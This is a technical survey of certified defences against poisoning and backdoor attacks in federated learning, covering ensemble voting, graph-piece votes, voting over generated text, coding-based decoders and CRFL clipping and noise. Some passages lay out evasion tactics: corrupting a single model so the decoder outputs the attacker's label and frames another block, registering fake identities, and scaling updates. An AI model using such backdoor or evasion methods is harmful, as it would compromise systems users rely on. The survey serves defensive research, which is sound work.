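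Larger federations have too many possible groups to train a model on each one. With 100 participants and $k = 10$, there are about 17 trillion. The server therefore trains models on a random sample of groups, typically 500, and uses their votes to estimate the vote shares across all groups. A standard confidence bound gives the lowest plausible value of $p_y$, and the server assumes that all the remaining votes go to the runner-up. Cao and colleagues set the confidence level so that the chance of any wrong certificate in the whole test set was at most one in a thousand.

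Estimating vote shares from a sample of models reduces the number of malicious participants a certificate covers. Suppose 450 of 500 sampled models agree on a label, in a federation of 1,000 participants with $k=10$. If the true vote shares were 0.9 for that label and 0.1 for the runner-up, the prediction would be safe against 49 malicious participants. But at the required confidence, the sample only establishes that the label's share $p_y$ is at least about 0.81, which is enough to certify the prediction against about 36.

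With these settings, Ensemble FL reached a certified accuracy of 88% on MNIST with 20 malicious participants out of 1,000. Certified accuracy fell to zero at 61 malicious participants, because even 500 unanimous votes show only that $p_y$ is at least 0.968, slightly below what the formula requires for 61.

Cao and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight. For any larger number of malicious participants, some training algorithm satisfies the same bounds on the vote shares but allows the label to change or tie. The algorithm a server actually uses may not be vulnerable to such an attack. A proof that relied on that algorithm's properties might certify the label against more malicious participants, but Cao and colleagues leave this to future work.

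### 100 malicious participants among 1,000

FLCert-D's headline result is a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST with 1,000 participants, 100 of them malicious, split into 500 groups. Each group has on average two participants and about 120 images. A prediction needs a lead of about 200 votes to be certified, and 351 votes for the correct digit are always enough. Most of these poorly trained models still agree on most images because digits are easy to recognise.

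The hash fills the groups unevenly. On average, about 68 of the 500 groups would have no participants and another 135 would have just one. Malicious participants with random IDs would sometimes share a group, so 100 of them would reach about 91 groups. The certificate still allows for 100 affected groups, because an attacker may be able to choose whom to compromise. When Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 different pairs of seeds for hashing and training, certified accuracy varied little.

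The FLCert experiments also covered CIFAR-10, the activity data and next-word prediction for Reddit posts. In each case, the number of groups limits how many malicious participants the vote can tolerate, because even a unanimous vote among $N$ models withstands at most $N/2$ changed votes.

| Dataset | Participants | Groups | Average group size | Most malicious participants a vote can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
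| MNIST | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 250 (25%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 10 (10%) |
| Activity recognition | 30 | 15 | 2 | 7 (23%) |
| Reddit | 80,000 | 500 | 160 | 250 (0.3%) |

As the Reddit row shows, adding participants to a large federation improves each model but does not raise the limit of 250 unless the server also trains more models.

On every dataset, a single model trained by plain averaging was more accurate than FLCert when no participants were malicious, but the single model's certified accuracy dropped to zero with one malicious participant. FLCert-P could not certify anything on CIFAR-10 or the activity data because it took votes from too few models. Even when 20 models vote unanimously, the lower bound on $p_y$ at the required confidence is only 0.45.

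On MNIST and Reddit, FLCert-D did better when few participants were malicious, and FLCert-P did better when many were. Polling error reduces the winning label's lead under FLCert-P, but its random groups often contain several malicious participants, so each additional one corrupts fewer new groups. On MNIST, a unanimous vote can withstand 270 malicious participants under FLCert-P and 250 under FLCert-D.

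A group can also use a robust aggregation rule. Cao and colleagues compared rules using 200 groups, so that each group had more than two participants, because Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are undefined for groups of two. Certified accuracy was about the same with averaging, the median and the trimmed mean. Krum did worse because it uses only one participant's update per round. FLTrust, which compares participants' updates with one the server computes on 100 clean examples of its own, did best when few participants were malicious.

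They also ran known attacks. A single model generally did as well as the vote or better when few participants were malicious, but the vote did better when many were. FLTrust resisted the attacks in both cases.

### Inputs that contain a trigger

Suppose someone photographs a stop sign with a yellow square on it. A user can run all the models on that photograph, count the votes and compute a certificate without knowing that the square is a trigger. The proof also holds if some of the votes are already malicious, because if the observed label leads by more than $2f$, changing $f$ votes back to what they would have been without the attack cannot change the winner. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, likewise stress that certificates of this kind do not assume clean training data.

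An attack can still reduce the number of predictions a user can certify by narrowing the leads. In the example above, 100 malicious participants could change the vote from 360 against 90 to 260 against 190. The label 7 still wins, as the certificate from the clean run guaranteed, but a user who sees only the new counts can certify it against at most 34 malicious participants. Cao and colleagues computed their certified accuracies from models trained without attackers. These figures are valid lower bounds on accuracy under attack, but a user could certify fewer predictions during an attack.

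The certificate guarantees only that the prediction matches a clean ensemble's, which may be wrong about the photograph. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that calling this a backdoor defence assumes the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. This assumption usually holds for small fixed patterns. In FLCert's tests, certified accuracy was about the same for triggered inputs as for ordinary ones. The assumption may fail for an optimised trigger such as IBA's, which fools even clean models. A clean ensemble could then vote for the wrong label by a wide margin, and that label would be certified.

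With natural triggers, certificates are likely to be scarcest on the rare inputs that edge-case attacks exploit. If a few participants have all the photographs of green cars, most models are trained without any. Their votes on green cars may then be split, and a narrow lead certifies a prediction against few malicious participants, if any. FLCert's experiments do not measure this, because their triggers were artificial patterns and a fixed phrase.

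### Small models, fake identities and uneven data

Training the group models requires no more work from participants than training a single model. In one MNIST comparison, the single model took 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the participants in each, so each participant took part in 100 rounds on average. The group models converged in fewer than 100 rounds because each had less data to fit. After 100 rounds, FLCert-D had a certified accuracy of 73% with 100 malicious participants, and longer training raised this only to 74%.

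Using the ensemble requires storing 500 models and running all of them for every prediction. Cao and colleagues consider this manageable, since the models can be compressed and run in parallel. That is plausible for small image classifiers but less so for large language models. Very small groups also weaken secure aggregation. In a group of two, each participant can subtract its own update from the sum to find the other's.

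The biggest drawback is usually lower accuracy, since each model learns from so little data. If a usable model needs the data of $s$ participants, the server can form at most $n/s$ disjoint groups and tolerate at most $n/(2s)$ malicious participants. SafeNet is meant for organisations that each have enough data to train a model alone, so $s=1$.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. Roughly, if a learner needs 100 clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of 10,000 can tolerate only on the order of 100 poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting among models trained on disjoint parts of the data is optimal up to a constant factor, provided each model is trained with the most data-efficient learner available.

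A constant factor can still matter in practice. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) holds a second vote between the two leading labels, and models that first chose another label also vote. The paper reports that one version improves on the previous best method by around 12% to 27%. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) takes another approach and uses each example to train several models, so their training sets overlap.

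Uneven data make the models trained by small groups less accurate. In the MNIST experiments, a setting $q$ controls how strongly each participant specialises in one digit. At $q=0.1$ the digits are evenly mixed, and at $q=0.5$ about half of a participant's images show the same digit. With 100 malicious participants, FLCert-D's certified accuracy fell from 81% at $q=0.1$ to 74% at $q=0.5$. At $q=0.9$, about 54 of a participant's 60 images show one digit, and a random group of ten has no specialist in about a third of the digits. Ensemble FL still had a certified accuracy of 83% at $q=0.9$ with ten malicious participants. When models have different gaps, a majority vote can apparently compensate for them, at least on an easy task.

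Fake identities are a more basic threat, because the certificate tolerates only a limited number of malicious accounts and one attacker can register many. If accounts are assigned to groups at random, about 350 fake ones will reach half of 500 groups. That is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote, however many honest participants there are. Fixed user IDs stop a participant from changing groups but not from registering again. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for a federation of known hospitals than for an app that anyone can install.

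### Votes over parts of the input

*Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a vote to limit the trigger instead of the number of malicious participants. The inputs are graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and the trigger is a small subgraph. Participants train one model together as usual, and it may well contain a backdoor.

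To classify a graph, the defence uses hashes of the node identifiers to divide it into $T$ pieces, so that each edge and each node's features appear in exactly one piece. The model labels each piece separately, and the defence outputs the most common label. A trigger that changes a total of $m$ edges and sets of node features can flip at most $m$ votes, so it cannot change the output if the most common label leads by more than $2m$ votes. For example, a trigger that fully connects four nodes changes up to six edges and four sets of features, so $m$ is at most 10.

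FLCert's certificate compares the predictions of models trained with and without malicious participants on the same test input, whereas the graph certificate compares one model's predictions on inputs with and without a trigger. The graph certificate holds however many participants are malicious, but it does not help if they have trained the model to misclassify clean graphs, or if the backdoor responds to a structure that occurs naturally.

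On a dataset of Bitcoin transactions, the model's ordinary accuracy was 73%. With 30 pieces, the defence correctly classified 44% of clean test graphs and certified them against any trigger with $m = 13$. With 50 pieces, that share rose to 58%. On two datasets of molecules and proteins, certified accuracy was much lower than ordinary accuracy, because a model trained on whole graphs often mislabels pieces. Further training on pieces helped with small, sparse graphs but hurt with larger, denser ones.

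Yang and colleagues also tested the defence on graphs carrying the trigger from their own attack, using only those on which the attack had worked. The vote gave none of these graphs the attacker's label and gave at least 92% the correct one. This result covers only the attack they tested, whereas the certificates for clean graphs cover every trigger up to the stated size.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives a certificate against an attacker who both alters a limited number of training examples and changes the test input by a limited distance. The method trains models on random subsamples with added noise and also adds noise to the test input. Bagging without noise is a special case. However, the certificate limits the number of altered examples rather than the number of malicious participants, so one participant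 with a thousand examples could reach the limit alone.

### Votes on generated text

Voting is harder to apply to language models because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token is therefore of little use unless the first nine are also certified. Requiring every token to stay the same may also be stricter than necessary, since many different answers are harmless.

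Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, where an attacker cannot change the output, from validity, where an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes how many votes an attacker must change to make a chosen token win. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 50 votes for A, 40 for B and 10 for C. Moving six votes from A to B changes the output. For C to win, the attacker must move at least 24 votes, 17 from A and seven from B, which leaves C with 34 and the others with 33 each. If only C is harmful, the model can tolerate about four times as much poisoning as the stability certificate suggests.

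In experiments with language models that call software tools, they certified that the calls would remain valid when an attacker could modify up to 0.5% of the training data. For models trained on human preferences, they certified that runs of eight tokens would remain stable. Voting reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

These certificates also count training examples. They would count participants if all of a participant's data went to the same model, since the proof only requires that each attacker can affect at most one vote. Generating each token would still require running every model in the ensemble. Ghitu and Wicker reduced the resulting delay by fine-tuning only part of each model, but this weakened the guarantees.

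## Overlapping groups and decoding: more data for each model

A majority vote among disjoint groups needs at least $2f+1$ models to tolerate $f$ malicious participants, so each model trains on at most $1/(2f+1)$ of the data. That is a third for one attacker, a fifth for two and a ninth for four. Qiao and colleagues object that this loses the benefit of training together, especially when participants' data differ. Their method puts each participant in several groups and replaces the vote with a decoder, which identifies the corrupted models from the pattern of disagreement between all the models. Each model can then train on half of the data or more, but the proof needs assumptions about the attack that the proof for voting does not.

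Overlap helps a little even with a plain vote. The $1/(2f+1)$ limit holds only for disjoint groups, although Qiao and colleagues state it for majority voting in general. If five participants form all ten possible pairs, each model trains on 40% of the data and one attacker reaches four of the ten models, so the six honest models still form a majority. In a large federation, if each model trains on a random share $\rho$ of the participants, $f$ attackers reach about $1-(1-\rho)^f$ of the models. A majority vote can work only if that is less than half, so $\rho$ must stay below 50% for one attacker, 29% for two and 16% for four. The decoder can exceed these limits.

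### Three models and one attacker

Divide the participants into blocks A, B and C, and train one model on A and B, one on A and C, and one on B and C. Each model uses two thirds of the data. A binary matrix, which Qiao and colleagues call a code, records who trains what. Its rows are the models AB, AC and BC, its columns are the blocks, and a 1 means that the model trains on that block:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

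Suppose an attacker in block A wants stop signs with a yellow square classified as speed-limit signs. Given such a sign, AB and AC output "speed limit" and BC outputs "stop", so a majority vote would be wrong. But only "stop" is consistent with the matrix. If "stop" is correct, the attacker reached AB and AC but not BC, which is true of anyone in block A. If "speed limit" were correct, the attacker would have reached only BC, and no participant is in BC alone. The same reasoning works for an attacker in B or C, so whenever these three models split two to one, the minority is right.

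### Detection, correction and tracking codes

Earlier work applied error-correcting codes to the gradients in joint training, whereas Qiao and colleagues apply them to the choice of groups. A model is exposed if its group includes at least one attacker, and clean otherwise. The paper defines three kinds of code, distinguished by which models up to $f$ attackers can expose.

| Code | Condition on the groups | What the server can learn from a disagreement |
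|---|---|---|
| Detection | No $f$ participants expose every model | That an attack is under way |
| Correction | Also, no two sets of up to $f$ participants expose exactly opposite models | The true label |
| Tracking | Also, no two sets of up to $f$ participants expose the same models | Who the attackers are |

Going from detection to correction requires at most one more model. Two sets of participants cannot expose opposite models if any two participants share at least one model, and adding a model trained on everybody's data guarantees this. Every attack exposes that model, so whenever the models disagree, its answer is the attacker's and the other label is right.

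The limit $f$ counts only attackers who share a trigger. Qiao and colleagues point out that a code designed to tolerate one attacker works even if every participant is malicious, as long as each uses a different trigger. Only one participant then affects the outputs for any given trigger.

### What the proof assumes about the attack

The argument relies on two assumptions. Independence means that the honest participants' data does not affect whether a backdoor works, so a backdoor that works in a model trained on everyone's data also works in a model trained on any group that includes the attacker. Determinism means that a triggered input always gets the same wrong label. If the clean models are also accurate, the outputs for a triggered input contain only the correct label and the attacker's label, and every exposed model outputs the attacker's.

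The decoder relies heavily on independence, as an example that is not in the paper shows. Suppose an attacker in block A gets the backdoor into AC but not into AB. AB and BC output "stop" and only AC outputs "speed limit", so a majority vote would be right. Under the decoder's rules, "stop" could be the true label only if an attacker had reached AC alone, but no block is in AC alone. "Speed limit" could be the true label if an attacker had reached AB and BC, and block B is in both. The decoder therefore outputs "speed limit", the attacker's label, and attributes the attack to block B.

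The attacker thus does better by corrupting one model than by corrupting two. This is easy in federated learning, because a participant sends a separate update for each model and can train honestly for AB. It is harder if participants upload their examples once and the server uses them in every model.

No other decoder could solve the problem for these three groups. Suppose the sign is a speed-limit sign, and an attacker in block B gets a backdoor with the target "stop" into BC but not into AB. AB and AC output "speed limit", and BC outputs "stop". If the sign is instead a stop sign, an attacker in block A who corrupts both AB and AC can produce the same outputs. The voting proof in the previous section avoids this problem because it allows for corrupted models giving any answer.

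### A decoder that weighs probabilities

Clean models also make mistakes, so real outputs often match none of the expected patterns. Qiao and colleagues therefore use a probabilistic decoder. It considers every combination of attackers, target label $t$ and true label $l$, and calculates how likely each combination is to produce the observed outputs. If model $i$ gives the label $y_i$, it contributes the factor

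$$\begin{cases} S\,\mathbb{1}[y_i=t]+(1-S)\,P_i(y_i\mid l) & \text{if the model is exposed,}\\ P_i(y_i\mid l) & \text{if it is clean.}\end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the assumed probability that the backdoor works in an exposed model. $P_i(y_i\mid l)$ is how often model $i$ gives the label $y_i$ to ordinary inputs of class $l$, which the server estimates from held-out data. The decoder multiplies the factors for all the models, adds up the results for each true label, and also includes the possibility of no attack. The experiments used a prior attack probability of 0.5, an $S$ of 0.99, and equal probabilities for zero, one, two and three attackers.

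This decoder allows for a backdoor that fails, but treats failure as a rare accident. In the case above, the backdoor works only in AC. Suppose there are ten classes, and that no attack and an attack by exactly one participant are equally likely. If clean models are right 99% of the time and spread their errors evenly, the decoder gives the attacker's label a probability of 94%. If they are right 90% of the time, the probability is 70%. More accurate models make the result worse, because an ordinary error becomes a less plausible explanation for AC's output.

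Lowering $S$ does not help either. With $S=0.5$, the decoder would follow the majority here, but it would also follow the majority when the backdoor works in both exposed models and the majority is wrong.

The theorems about codes still hold for ideal outputs, but they no longer guarantee the decoder's answer. The decoder returns the most likely label under an assumed model of the attacker. A real attacker may not behave as assumed, so the label is not certified in the sense used for voting. The formula also treats the models' errors as independent, which is doubtful for models that share much of their training data.

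### How many models a code needs

Every set of $f$ participants must be absent from at least one model, or those participants could corrupt all the models at once. Suppose there are exactly $f+r$ participants and each model trains on $r$ of them. A model then leaves out exactly $f$ participants, so each set of $f$ needs a model of its own. The number of models is therefore at least

$$\binom{f+r}{f}.$$

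Training one model on each group of $r$ participants reaches this bound, and Qiao and colleagues prove that no other code does. For $r>1$, any two participants share a group, so the code also corrects attacks without additional models. For $r=1$, correction takes one additional model.

They construct the matrix recursively. Writing $C^{(f,r)}$ for the code with $f+r$ participants,

$$C^{(f,r)}=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{1} & C^{(f,r-1)}\\ \mathbf{0} & C^{(f-1,r)}\end{pmatrix}.$$

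The first column represents one participant. The upper rows are the groups containing that participant and $r-1$ others, and the lower rows are the groups of $r$ other participants.

For larger federations, they duplicate columns, replacing each participant in a small code with a block of participants. Suppose there are 12 participants, two of them malicious, and each model should train on half the data. The code for $f=2$ and $r=2$ has four columns and six rows. Repeating each column three times gives four blocks of three participants and six models, trained on AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Two attackers can be in at most two blocks, so the model trained on the other two is clean. Disjoint groups would have given each model only a fifth of the data. The same six models would be enough for 1,200 participants with two attackers.

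The cost rises steeply when the number of attackers grows with the federation. If a sixth of the participants are malicious and each model still trains on half of the data, this construction needs the following numbers of models:

| Participants | Attackers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 30 | 5 | 252 |
| 60 | 10 | 184,756 |

Column duplication is not always optimal, but a counting argument shows that no code avoids exponential growth in the number of models. Sixty participants can form about 75 billion sets of ten, and a model trained on 30 participants leaves out about 30 million of those sets. Since at least one model must leave out each set, any code needs at least 2,510 models. More generally, it needs at least $2^f$ models if each trains on half of the data. Decoding is also slow, because the number of possible sets of attackers grows roughly as $n^f$.

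Qiao and colleagues conclude that no scalable method can both train each model on a large share of the data and tolerate a large share of attackers. They suggest using models that need less computation or sharing part of the computation between models. However, sharing trained layers would let an attacker affect models that are supposed to be clean.

The paper does not consider dropping the independence and determinism assumptions, but the same counting applies. If exposed models may answer anything, guaranteeing the correct label requires that no set of $2f$ participants exposes every model. Otherwise two different sets of $f$ attackers can produce the same outputs from inputs with different true labels, as in the example of blocks A and B. When the condition holds, the correct label is the only one for which some set of $f$ participants exposes every model that disagrees with it.

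The six models trained on pairs of four blocks meet this condition for one attacker. The attacker exposes three models. The other three give the true label, and no participant is in all of them. Under the original assumptions, the same six models tolerate two attackers, but tolerating two arbitrary attackers with half of the data per model takes 70 models. Overlapping groups can therefore give each model more data than a vote allows, even against arbitrary attackers, but this argument still requires every clean model to be right.

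### Experiments with 12 participants

Qiao and colleagues tested codes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 12 participants, up to three of them malicious. Each attacker added a random 3×3-pixel trigger to 5% of its images and changed those images' labels. The experiments covered evenly divided data and three degrees of heterogeneity. In the most extreme, a participant's images came mostly from a few classes.

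With no attackers, the decoder slightly reduced accuracy because it misclassified some honest disagreements as attacks. Disjoint groups still generally had the lowest accuracy on clean data, and their disadvantage grew as the data became more uneven. Voting among overlapping groups performed poorly once each model used more data than the vote could tolerate. Randomly chosen groups did better with the decoder than with a vote, but not as well as the designed codes, especially when each model trained on half the data.

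The designed codes tolerated fewer attackers than the theory guarantees. The table lists the minimum number of clean models, left when each attacker is in a different block.

| | Code designed for two attackers | Code designed for four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Data per model | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Number of models | 6 | 15 |
| Clean models left with 1 attacker | 3 | 10 |
| With 2 attackers | 1 | 6 |
| With 3 attackers | 0 | 3 |
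| With 4 attackers | 0 | 1 |
| Attackers tolerated in tests | 1 | 3, the most tested |

When a code faces the most attackers it is designed to tolerate, the right answer may depend on a single clean model. With two attackers and six models, five models can agree on one label while the sixth gives another. Qiao and colleagues note that the same outputs arise if there is no attack and one model makes a mistake. A single attacker produces a three-to-three split, which is much less ambiguous because three clean models would have to make the same mistake to produce it. In these tests, the codes worked as long as at least three clean models remained.

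The attackers poisoned their data in the same way whichever code the server used. None tried to make a backdoor work in only some of the models, so the good results do not show that the decoder withstands the attack described above.

### Identifying the attackers

A correction code made by duplicating columns can at best trace an attack to a block, because everyone in a block trains the same models. Qiao and colleagues add models to tell individual participants apart, using matrices from group testing, a method devised to find a few defective items in a large population by testing pooled samples. Such matrices typically need a number of models proportional to $f^2\log n$. The server can identify an attacker only after someone has triggered the backdoor, because the evidence is how the models disagree about a triggered input.

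They tested two tracking codes with 16 participants and evenly divided data. With the code designed for one attacker, each model was trained on data from at least 11 participants. With the code designed for two attackers, the minimum was four. The table gives the average numbers of attackers and honest participants that the decoder flagged as malicious.

| Dataset | Actual attackers | One-attacker code: attackers named | Honest participants named | Two-attacker code: attackers named | Honest participants named |
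|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.72 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.36 | 0.36 |

Both codes did well on MNIST up to their designed number of attackers. Beyond that number, the one-attacker code still identified one participant as the attacker, usually the wrong one, because the decoder selects the smallest set of attackers that fits the outputs. A server that expelled participants on this evidence would mostly expel honest ones. An attacker could also frame someone, as the attacker in block A did to block B. Codes without the additional models identified attackers little better than guessing.

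### Later uses of overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) also combines overlapping groups with decoding, but uses them to find malicious participants during training. It does not cite Qiao and colleagues. Under secure aggregation, the server tests each group's combined model, decodes the results to identify the likely attackers, and trains a single model with everyone else.

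Overlap can weaken secure aggregation. If each block contained one participant, a server with the sums for AB, AC and BC could recover A's update as (AB + AC − BC)/2. Xhemrishi and colleagues choose their groups to prevent this. In their main experiments, 15 participants form eight groups of four, and any combination of the sums mixes at least four participants.

In one CIFAR-10 test, five of the 15 participants labelled their images of horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model made the same mistake on 38.4% of horses. The geometric median reduced this to 25.2%, and one version of FedGT reduced it to 5.3%. On images of skin lesions, where participants' data differed greatly, that version reduced the share of melanomas classified as moles from 38.7% to 17.7%, but accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 60.3% to 54.9% because the decoder removed too many participants.

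These results do not carry over to backdoors. The server tests each group's model on 100 validation images. This can expose a model that confuses horses with deer, but it misses a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in any of the images. FedGT also provides no certificate.

Other later methods keep the majority vote and so need no assumptions about how an attack behaves. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* splits the data into small parts, gives each part to $d$ models and trains $d$ times as many models, so each model has no more data than with disjoint groups. The method improves on disjoint groups by counting the votes at risk more tightly. Some of the $d$ models that a poisoned part reaches may already vote for the runner-up, and poisoning them cannot increase the runner-up's total. Compared with disjoint groups, the method certified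 up to 3.05 percentage points more of the test images on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on German traffic signs.

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) avoids overlapping groups because training many models takes a lot of resources, and because randomly drawn groups can give low certified accuracy against small numbers of attackers. It keeps the groups disjoint but gives each a better mix of data. Every participant first trains for one pass over its own data. The server clusters the resulting updates to infer which participants have similar data, then spreads each cluster across the groups. The paper reports that, in tests where different types of participant had no classes in common, this method tolerated nearly twice as many malicious participants as random grouping.

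However, this grouping weakens the voting proof because a false update, unlike a hashed user ID, could change the membership of several groups and so change more than one vote. The usual certificate therefore applies only to participants who become malicious after the server has formed the groups.

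## Clipping and added noise as bounds on a participant's influence

Voting among groups requires training many models, each on only part of the data. A server can instead train a single model on everyone's data and limit how far each participant moves it. The server clips each update to a maximum length, then adds enough random noise to mask any change an attacker could still make. In early tests, which came without a proof, clipping and noise stopped single large updates but not attackers who spread their changes over many rounds. Researchers have since used the two measures to derive certificates, each valid for attacks up to a limited size.

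### How CRFL certifies a prediction

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presented the first general method for certifying a federated model against backdoors. At the end of each round, the server averages the updates as usual. It then clips the whole model so that its parameter vector has length at most $\rho_t$, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to every parameter. Participants start the next round from this noisy model. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 copies of the final model, adds fresh noise to each, and classifies inputs by a majority vote among the copies. These copies require no separate training, unlike the voting models in FLCert.

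The certificate covers one kind of attack, in which $f$ participants strike together in a single round $s$. They add a trigger to some of their examples, train on them, and multiply their updates by a constant before sending them, as in model replacement. Let $b$ be the length of the change to each poisoned example, which for an image is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The vote has the same winner as in a clean run if $b < R$, where

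$$R=\sqrt{\frac{D^*\,\sigma_s^2}{2f L_z^2\,\sum_{i=1}^{f}(a_i\gamma_i\tau_i\eta_i r_i)^2\,\prod_{t=s+1}^{T}\bigl(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t)-1\bigr)}}$$

and

$$D^*=-\ln\bigl(1-(\sqrt{p_y}-\sqrt{p_z})^2\bigr).$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| $p_y$, $p_z$ | Lower bound on the top label's vote share, upper bound on the runner-up's | Differs by image |
| $f$ | Malicious participants | 1 |
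| $a_i$ | Attacker's weight in the average | 1/20 |
| $\gamma_i$ | Factor by which the attacker scales its update | 10 |
| $\tau_i$, $\eta_i$ | Local steps per round, size of each step | 30, 0.001 |
| $r_i$ | Poisoned share of each of the attacker's batches | 5/100 |
| $L_z$ | Most that an example's gradient changes when the example changes by length 1 | 4.12 |
| $s$ | Round of the attack | 10 |
| $T$ | Last round | At convergence |
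| $\rho_t$, $\sigma_t$ | Clipping limit, noise per parameter | $2+0.1t$, 0.01 |
| $\Phi$ | Cumulative normal distribution | |

With these values and vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, the certified radius $R$ is about 1.29. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1, so the certificate covers a one-pixel trigger but not a white 3×3 square on a black background, which has length 3. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the allowance for sampling error leaves $p_y$ at 0.94, so $R$ reaches only about 2.0.

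### From a small change in the data to an unchanged vote

The proof compares the attacked run with a hypothetical clean run. Both runs have the same model until round $s$. In that round, the poisoned examples change an attacker's gradient by at most $r_i L_z b$ at each local step. After $\tau_i$ steps, the attacker's local models in the two runs are at most $2\tau_i\eta_i r_i L_z b$ apart. Scaling and averaging multiply this distance by $a_i\gamma_i$.

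The server then adds Gaussian noise, which turns each model into a distribution of possible models centred on the original. If the centres of two such distributions are a distance $v$ apart, their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily they can be told apart, is $v^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The MNIST attackers used a trigger of length 0.1, which gives a distance of 0.0006 and a divergence of 0.0019.

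Every later round applies the same random operation to both distributions, which cannot make them easier to tell apart. Clipping and noise also bring the distributions closer together. Two clipped models are at most $2\rho$ apart, so the distributions around them overlap after the server adds noise, and each round multiplies the divergence by at most $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1$.

A small enough divergence cannot change the winning label. Suppose 70% of the copies vote for "stop", 10% for "speed limit" and 20% for other labels. The closest vote distribution in which the two leading labels tie gives each of them 36% and the other labels 27% in total. Its divergence from the observed vote is 0.316, so any smaller divergence between the clouds leaves "stop" as the winner. $D^*$ is this limit for general vote shares.

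### Why later rounds add almost nothing

At $\rho=\sigma$, the factor per round is 0.68, so twenty honest rounds would cut the divergence to about 0.05% of its original value and enlarge the certified radius 45-fold. At $\rho=5\sigma$, the factor is 0.9999994, and halving the divergence would take about 1.2 million rounds.

Xie and colleagues used noise of 0.01 and clipping limits above 2, so $\rho/\sigma$ was over 200 and the factor has more than 8,000 nines after the decimal point. The largest certified radius did not grow with more training, and they attributed this to numerical problems in computing $\Phi$. More precise arithmetic would not help, because the exact factor is that close to 1.

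The server can't solve this by adding more noise either, because the noise would be far larger than the model. The MNIST model has 7,840 weights, so its noise vector is about $\sqrt{7840}\,\sigma\approx 89\sigma$ long. That is 89 times the length of the clipped model at $\rho=\sigma$, and 18 times at $\rho=5\sigma$. Honest rounds did bring the attacked and clean models closer together in the experiments, but at usable noise levels the proof accounts for almost none of this effect.

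The factor has a further problem, because the divergence bound describes the final model's distribution over all the noise added in training, while the server takes its votes around the one model it has trained. For convex losses, giving both runs the same noise in every round fixes this. Honest gradient steps then never push the two models further apart, so the distance in round $s$ also bounds the distance at the end. The same certificate therefore holds with every factor set to 1, which does not weaken it at the paper's settings.

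### What the attacker can choose

The attacker controls much of what determines $R$. Adding a second identical attacker halves the radius to 0.64. A single attacker that scales its update by 100 instead of 10 reduces it to 0.13, or to 0.006 if it also poisons every example in its batches. The server sees neither the batches nor the scaling, so it can compute a radius only by assuming values for these choices. Cao and colleagues object on these grounds that a single malicious participant can break the guarantee by using any attack other than the one CRFL considers.

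Clipping the model limits arbitrary attacks, but far too weakly. An attacker that can move the clipped model anywhere within the clipping radius $\rho$ can put it as far as $2\rho$ from the clean model, which gives a divergence of $2\rho^2/\sigma^2$. At $\rho=200\sigma$ this is 80,000, while even a unanimous vote tolerates only 0.75.

The proof also needs a smooth, convex loss, which rules out neural networks. The certificate guarantees agreement with a hypothetical clean run in which the attackers are honest but still scale up their updates, not with one in which every participant has an ordinary weight.

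Labels are a more serious problem. The general theorem allows a poisoned example to have a new label, but the formula for $L_z$ used in the experiments covers only changes to the input. The attackers in those experiments relabelled their MNIST images as 0. For this type of classifier, relabelling an image changes its gradient by $\sqrt2$ times the image's length. A typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9, so the change is about 13. At the paper's settings, the proof tolerates at most 8.2 per poisoned example even when the vote is unanimous. Counting the labels would thus put the tested attack outside the certificate. (The derivation of $L_z$ also takes inputs to have length at most 1, although scaling 784 pixels to between 0 and 1 allows lengths up to 28.)

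Xie and colleagues outline ways to relax some of the limits, but give no certified results for them. For attacks repeated at intervals, one could apply the divergence bound to each interval and carry the difference between the models forward. An edge-case attack, which uses naturally rare inputs, could be treated as replacing whole examples. This would need a very large $b$, because two unrelated images are much further apart than an image and its copy with a small trigger.

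### CRFL in experiments

The original experiments used logistic regression on MNIST, on a larger set of handwritten digits and letters, and on a lending company's records, split by US state. Adding more noise during training extended the certificate to larger triggers but lowered accuracy. More honest participants also enlarged the certified radius by reducing each attacker's weight.

Replacing the average with a geometric median gave very large radii, since the median assigned the attackers little weight. These radii are doubtful as certificates because the proof cancels the honest updates, assuming they enter both runs identically. Under a geometric median, every participant's weight depends on all the updates, so an attacker can change the weights of honest participants, which the formula does not account for.

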